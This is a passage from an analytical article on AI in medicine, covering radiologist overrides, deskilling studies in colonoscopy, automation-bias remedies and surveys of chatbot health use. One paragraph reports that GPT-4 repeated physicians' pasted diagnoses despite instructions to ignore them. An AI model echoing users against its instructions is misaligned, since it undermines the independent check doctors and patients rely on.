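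If radiologists could only override the AI after the fact, the software would have sent out the results and a radiologist would have had to notice the wrong ones. Most results would have been "no cancer", and radiologists would have had little reason to reopen them. MASAI instead used the AI to decide where a second radiologist was most likely to be useful. Of the arrangements in the earlier blood pressure example, this is closest to the one where the AI advises and the provider decides. MASAI's success supports using AI this way, but it is not evidence that a power to override would work as well.

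Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit AI because its work is easy to check. A radiologist can judge a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis in a complicated case takes nearly as much thought as making one. This would explain why AI helped in mammography but not in Goh's trial, but it remains a guess because neither trial tested it.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers raises the figure even if some would never have caused harm. The trial counted the cancers found at screening and those that appeared before the next screening, and defined sensitivity as the share found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when treatment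 could have been harder. Others may have been harmless, but the trial did not measure how many were, nor did it measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Loss of skill

Doctors need their own medical knowledge to correct the AI, and many clinicians worry that relying on it will erode that knowledge. In the worked example with an AI that is wrong 4% of the time, review by a doctor with c = 0.5 lowers the error rate to 3.92%. If the doctor's skill declined and c fell to 0.4, review would raise the error rate to 4.32%.

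Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, the researchers counted only colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centers introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

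A 6-point drop in three months is large, and the measure matters to patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Once a center has AI, doctors might reserve it for patients likely to have polyps, so the patients examined without it would be less likely to have them. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Seasonal changes or staff workload could also have contributed.

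In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
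|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a lasting decline as large as the Polish one, at least on this measure. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often, and two just as often.

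The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would not help hospitals that intend to keep using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software, because it didn't help them find more polyps.

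The results for inexperienced doctors are less certain. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven were gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after they began using it, but changes over time could also have hidden a loss of skill there. There is some evidence of skill loss in one procedure, but no good estimate of how much to expect elsewhere.

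### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling doctors when to be suspicious of an AI's recommendations seems to improve their diagnostic reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

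The light showed the average rating that three language models from different families gave the advice, not ChatGPT's own confidence. This may work less well in practice than in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose and another model could probably spot many of them. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will be green. The physicians got the general accuracy figure and the light together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

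Explanations have a mixed record. They did not undo the damage from the biased model in Jabbour's experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

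How an AI explains its diagnosis may matter more than whether it explains it at all. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was itself correct.

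| What GPT-4 provided | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. But they were no better at rejecting wrong answers than radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they followed right answers more often, and partly because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it didn't. Automation bias was worst among radiologists who saw the list, perhaps because they assumed its five options covered every possibility.

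A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis must also find the right one. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, yet their overall accuracy was below its 80%. Given how often they followed its right answers, they could have corrected at most about 37% of its wrong ones. In the other cases where they rejected a wrong diagnosis, theySettled on another wrong one. All of these rejections would be recorded as overrides in a log, whether or not the doctor's own diagnosis was right.

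In Everett's trial, having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer was no better overall, and it was 8.9 points worse for the final diagnosis and next steps. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped most when they came before the doctor had formed a view. Judging first is a popular idea because a doctor who has already committed to an answer should be harder to sway. These results make sense if the AI is usually right, since that doctor may resist good advice as well as bad. Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their trial provides little evidence on whether judging first would protect patients from a bad recommendation.

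Having the physicians judge first also had an unexpected effect on the AI. They pasted their answers into the system, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases, GPT-4's list, which was meant to be independent, included all of the physician's original diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A clinic could avoid this by having the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's. Finding the time would be harder, because cases took more than ten minutes each in either order, far longer than a doctor with hundreds of AI decisions to review in a day could spare.

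If doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a hospital can measure whether their reviews improve care, even if judging first doesn't improve it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Once experts have established the right answer for each case, such records show how often doctors corrected the AI and how often it led them to abandon a correct diagnosis. Good software makes few errors, so a hospital needs many cases to estimate how often doctors correct them. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 cases will contain about 20 errors, and an estimate that doctors correct half of them would have a margin of error of 22 points. The hospital would need about 19,000 cases to reduce that margin to 5 points.

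## What people already do without a doctor's review

Hospitals can measure how well their doctors review AI decisions, but when someone asks a chatbot about a symptom at home, usually no doctor reviews the answer. Between a quarter and a third of American adults now use AI for health information, depending on the poll. Some of the people who tell pollsters they want a doctor to be able to override the AI may already be using it without a doctor's review.

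*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese, April 2026) reported that 25% of adults had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. The West Health-Gallup survey behind that figure covered 5,660 adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025, and West Health gives its margin of sampling error as 2.1 points. Other pollsters found slightly more use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 32% had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, published in August, reported that 34% of respondents in June said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

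In a May 2026 KFF poll, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

### Seeking information, acting alone and accepting a decision

Readers comparing polls can easily confuse three uses of medical AI. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash and then sees a doctor has only sought information, while one who buys a cream based on the chatbot's answer and stays home has acted on AI advice alone. Gallup's November question describes a third case, in which software at a clinic chooses the cream and a doctor can change it.

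| Finding | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for health information or advice (West Health-Gallup) | 25% of adults | Seeking information |
| Use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms (Pew) | 25% of adults | Seeking information |
| Use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor (Pew) | 15% of adults | Seeking information, which may lead to acting alone |
| Did not follow up with a doctor after asking AI about physical health (KFF) | 42% of those users | Possibly acting alone |
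| Did not see a provider because of AI advice (West Health-Gallup) | 14% of recent users | Acting alone |
| Comfortable with AI decisions that a provider can override (Gallup, November 2026) | 56% of adults with a recent primary care visit | Accepting an AI decision within a provider's care |

Only the last figure is about AI decisions in a provider's care, and it measures what people say they would accept. The other figures cover what people have done with a chatbot or a search engine's AI summary.

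According to Pew Research Center's summary, a quarter of Americans use chatbots "to diagnose symptoms", but its questionnaire used the milder phrase "figure out what's causing symptoms". A person can use a chatbot to look for possible causes and then book an appointment to find out which is right. In the same survey, 22% of adults used a chatbot to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% used one to help understand lab results.

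Respondents to the West Health-Gallup survey mostly combined AI with ordinary care. Among those who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 59% said they did so partly because they preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% partly because they preferred to do it after a visit. Raynes and Maese report that 46% of users felt more confident talking to a provider because of the AI. The most common topics were nutrition or exercise (59%) and physical symptoms (58%), and many questions about diet would never have reached a doctor anyway.

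### How many act on AI advice alone

KFF's figures on who followed up with a provider look like the best evidence that people do without a doctor. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 58% did not follow up with a professional. These groups make up about 12% and 9% of all adults.

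But people who didn't follow up didn't necessarily act on the advice. A rash may have cleared up, or the user may have ignored the answer. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a test result after an appointment may have no reason to go back. The 42% could also leave out some people who did act alone, such as someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and told the doctor a month later.

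West Health-Gallup's 14% is better evidence because it counts only recent users who said AI information or advice had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. If 25% of adults are recent users, this is about 3.5% of adults. Raynes and Maese put the number at 14 million people, but 14% of the 66 million users West Health reports is only about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to use than the count.

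West Health adds that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. That would be surprisingly high if it referred to the same 30 days. It may instead be the share who said that AI had not kept them from a visit, including people who didn't need one.

Skipping a visit is not necessarily a mistake, since a chatbot can be right that a mild cold will pass without treatment. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that seemed sensible to them. Powers Health's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents in Ohio State's survey had used AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. This is hard to reconcile with polls in which only about a third of adults use AI for health at all.

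### When a doctor is too expensive or too slow

One explanation for this behavior is that people do want a doctor's check but go without it when they can't easily get one. Many of West Health-Gallup's recent users gave reasons of this kind:

| Reason for using AI | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted help outside normal business hours | 42% |
| Did not want to pay for a doctor's visit | 27% |
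| Did not have time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Could not access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Were unable to pay for a doctor's visit | 14% |

These are reasons for turning to AI, and some of the same people may have seen a doctor later. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether a problem is worth taking time off for an appointment.

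The differences by income support this explanation. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 32% of users earning under $40,000 named the cost of a provider as a major reason, compared with 19% of all users.

Among KFF's users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and older. Young users were also less likely to follow up. KFF reports that 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so about 58% of young users did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. Some of that gap probably exists because younger people are healthier and have less reason to see a doctor.

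People who get health information from AI also seem to know that it is less reliable than what a health care provider tells them. For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025. Of those who got health information from chatbots, 18% called it highly accurate and 48% called it highly convenient. Of those who got it from health care providers, 65% called it highly accurate. Only 4% of the recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information.

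The evidence on insurance is weaker. Pew found that uninsured people were slightly more likely than insured people to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age and income. Healthcare Dive reports that 11% of uninsured people and 7% of insured people did so often or extremely often. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, but uninsured adults were no more likely to use it for physical health.

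Cost can't be the main reason for AI use overall, because people with more money use it more. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, though KFF's May poll found little difference by income. Higher-income people are more likely to use chatbots for anything, so they are more likely to ask about their health. Lower-income people ask less often, but those who do are much more likely to be asking because they can't afford a doctor.

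### Whether the condition is weaker than it sounds

Vaidya writes that Americans accept AI decisions "but only if" a clinician can review and override them. Perhaps this condition is less a firm demand than a preference that people drop as soon as it is inconvenient. In the West Health-Gallup survey, the most common reasons for using AI were wanting answers quickly and wanting additional information (both 71%), followed by curiosity (67%). Even a person with good insurance and a regular doctor can have all of these reasons.

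KFF's figures also suggest that cost and access don't explain every missing follow-up. Among people who had used AI for physical or mental health, 19% named cost as a major reason for using it and 18% named having no provider or appointment. Even if nobody named both, the total would be 37%, below the 42% who did not follow up on a physical health question. The two groups must overlap, and some of those people did see a doctor. So a good part of the 42% probably had no serious difficulty seeing one, though many may not have needed to.

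Some users may also think the AI is good enough. In KFF's poll, 65% said they used it partly because its information was as reliable as a provider's, although only 18% called this a major reason. KFF also found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 33% in West Health-Gallup's survey. The answer choices may account for much of this difference, because West Health-Gallup also let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and another 33% chose that answer.

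KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among adults who had entered such information, 65% said they were concerned about its privacy, but only a quarter were very concerned. If people treat a doctor's oversight as they treat privacy, many would say they want it but go without it to get a quick answer. However, sharing a test result does no immediate harm that the user can see, whereas a wrong treatment can make the user ill.

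People can also use chatbots freely and still mean what they told Gallup, because a chatbot at home gives advice and the user decides what to do with it. In Gallup's question the AI makes the decision, so the patient has more reason to want somebody qualified who can reverse it. Most of what a person can do on a chatbot's advice alone is fairly minor, such as resting, changing diet or buying an over-the-counter product. Prescription drugs usually still require a licensed prescriber. Verasight found the clearest preference for human providers in decisions about medicines, which fits the idea that people want a doctor to be able to override AI in larger matters but are less strict about small ones.

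There is strong evidence that cost and access help explain why poorer and younger users go without a doctor's review, but much of the behavior has other causes. In those other cases, people don't seem to insist on a review when deciding whether to contact a doctor about a minor symptom. These polls offer very little evidence that people would give up a doctor's check on a serious diagnosis or a new prescription.

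### Whether the same people do both

West Health-Gallup asked about AI use in late 2025, KFF asked in February, March and May 2026, and Gallup published its result on overrides in November. The respondents and dates differed, so the surveys can't show that the same people who demand an override also go without one. The 14% of recent users who skipped a visit could all belong to the minority who would not call themselves comfortable with AI decisions even under a doctor's control, or to the group who would accept AI without any override.

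Pew comes closer because it asked the same 3,488 people in June about their own chatbot use and about AI in their diagnosis and treatment, the subject of the October report by Yam and colleagues. The two sets of answers differ in an interesting way by age and income:

| Group | Use chatbots for health | Comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 44% | 23% |
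| Ages 30–49 | 40% | 29% |
| Ages 50–64 | 32% | 34% |
| Ages 65 and older | 17% | 34% |
| Upper income | 48% | 43% |
| Lower income | 28% | 22% |

Higher-income adults use chatbots more and are more comfortable with AI in their care. Young adults, however, use chatbots for health more than any other age group but are the least comfortable when a doctor uses AI. Among adults under 30, 44% used chatbots for health and 68% were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI, so at least 12% must have been in both groups. Sampling error could make the true minimum smaller, but probably not zero.

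Those young adults are uneasy about doctors using AI but use it themselves. They may lack a regular doctor, or they may mind AI less when they ask the questions themselves. Among adults of all ages who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 21% use chatbots for health. But Pew's question about comfort didn't mention a doctor's power to override the AI, so this overlap doesn't show that anyone insists on a doctor's check and then goes without it.

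Gallup may already have the data to check whether people who had skipped a visit on a chatbot's advice were less likely to want a provider to be able to override AI a year later. It drew the 2025 sample from its standing panel, and if it used the same panel for the November survey, some people may have answered both.
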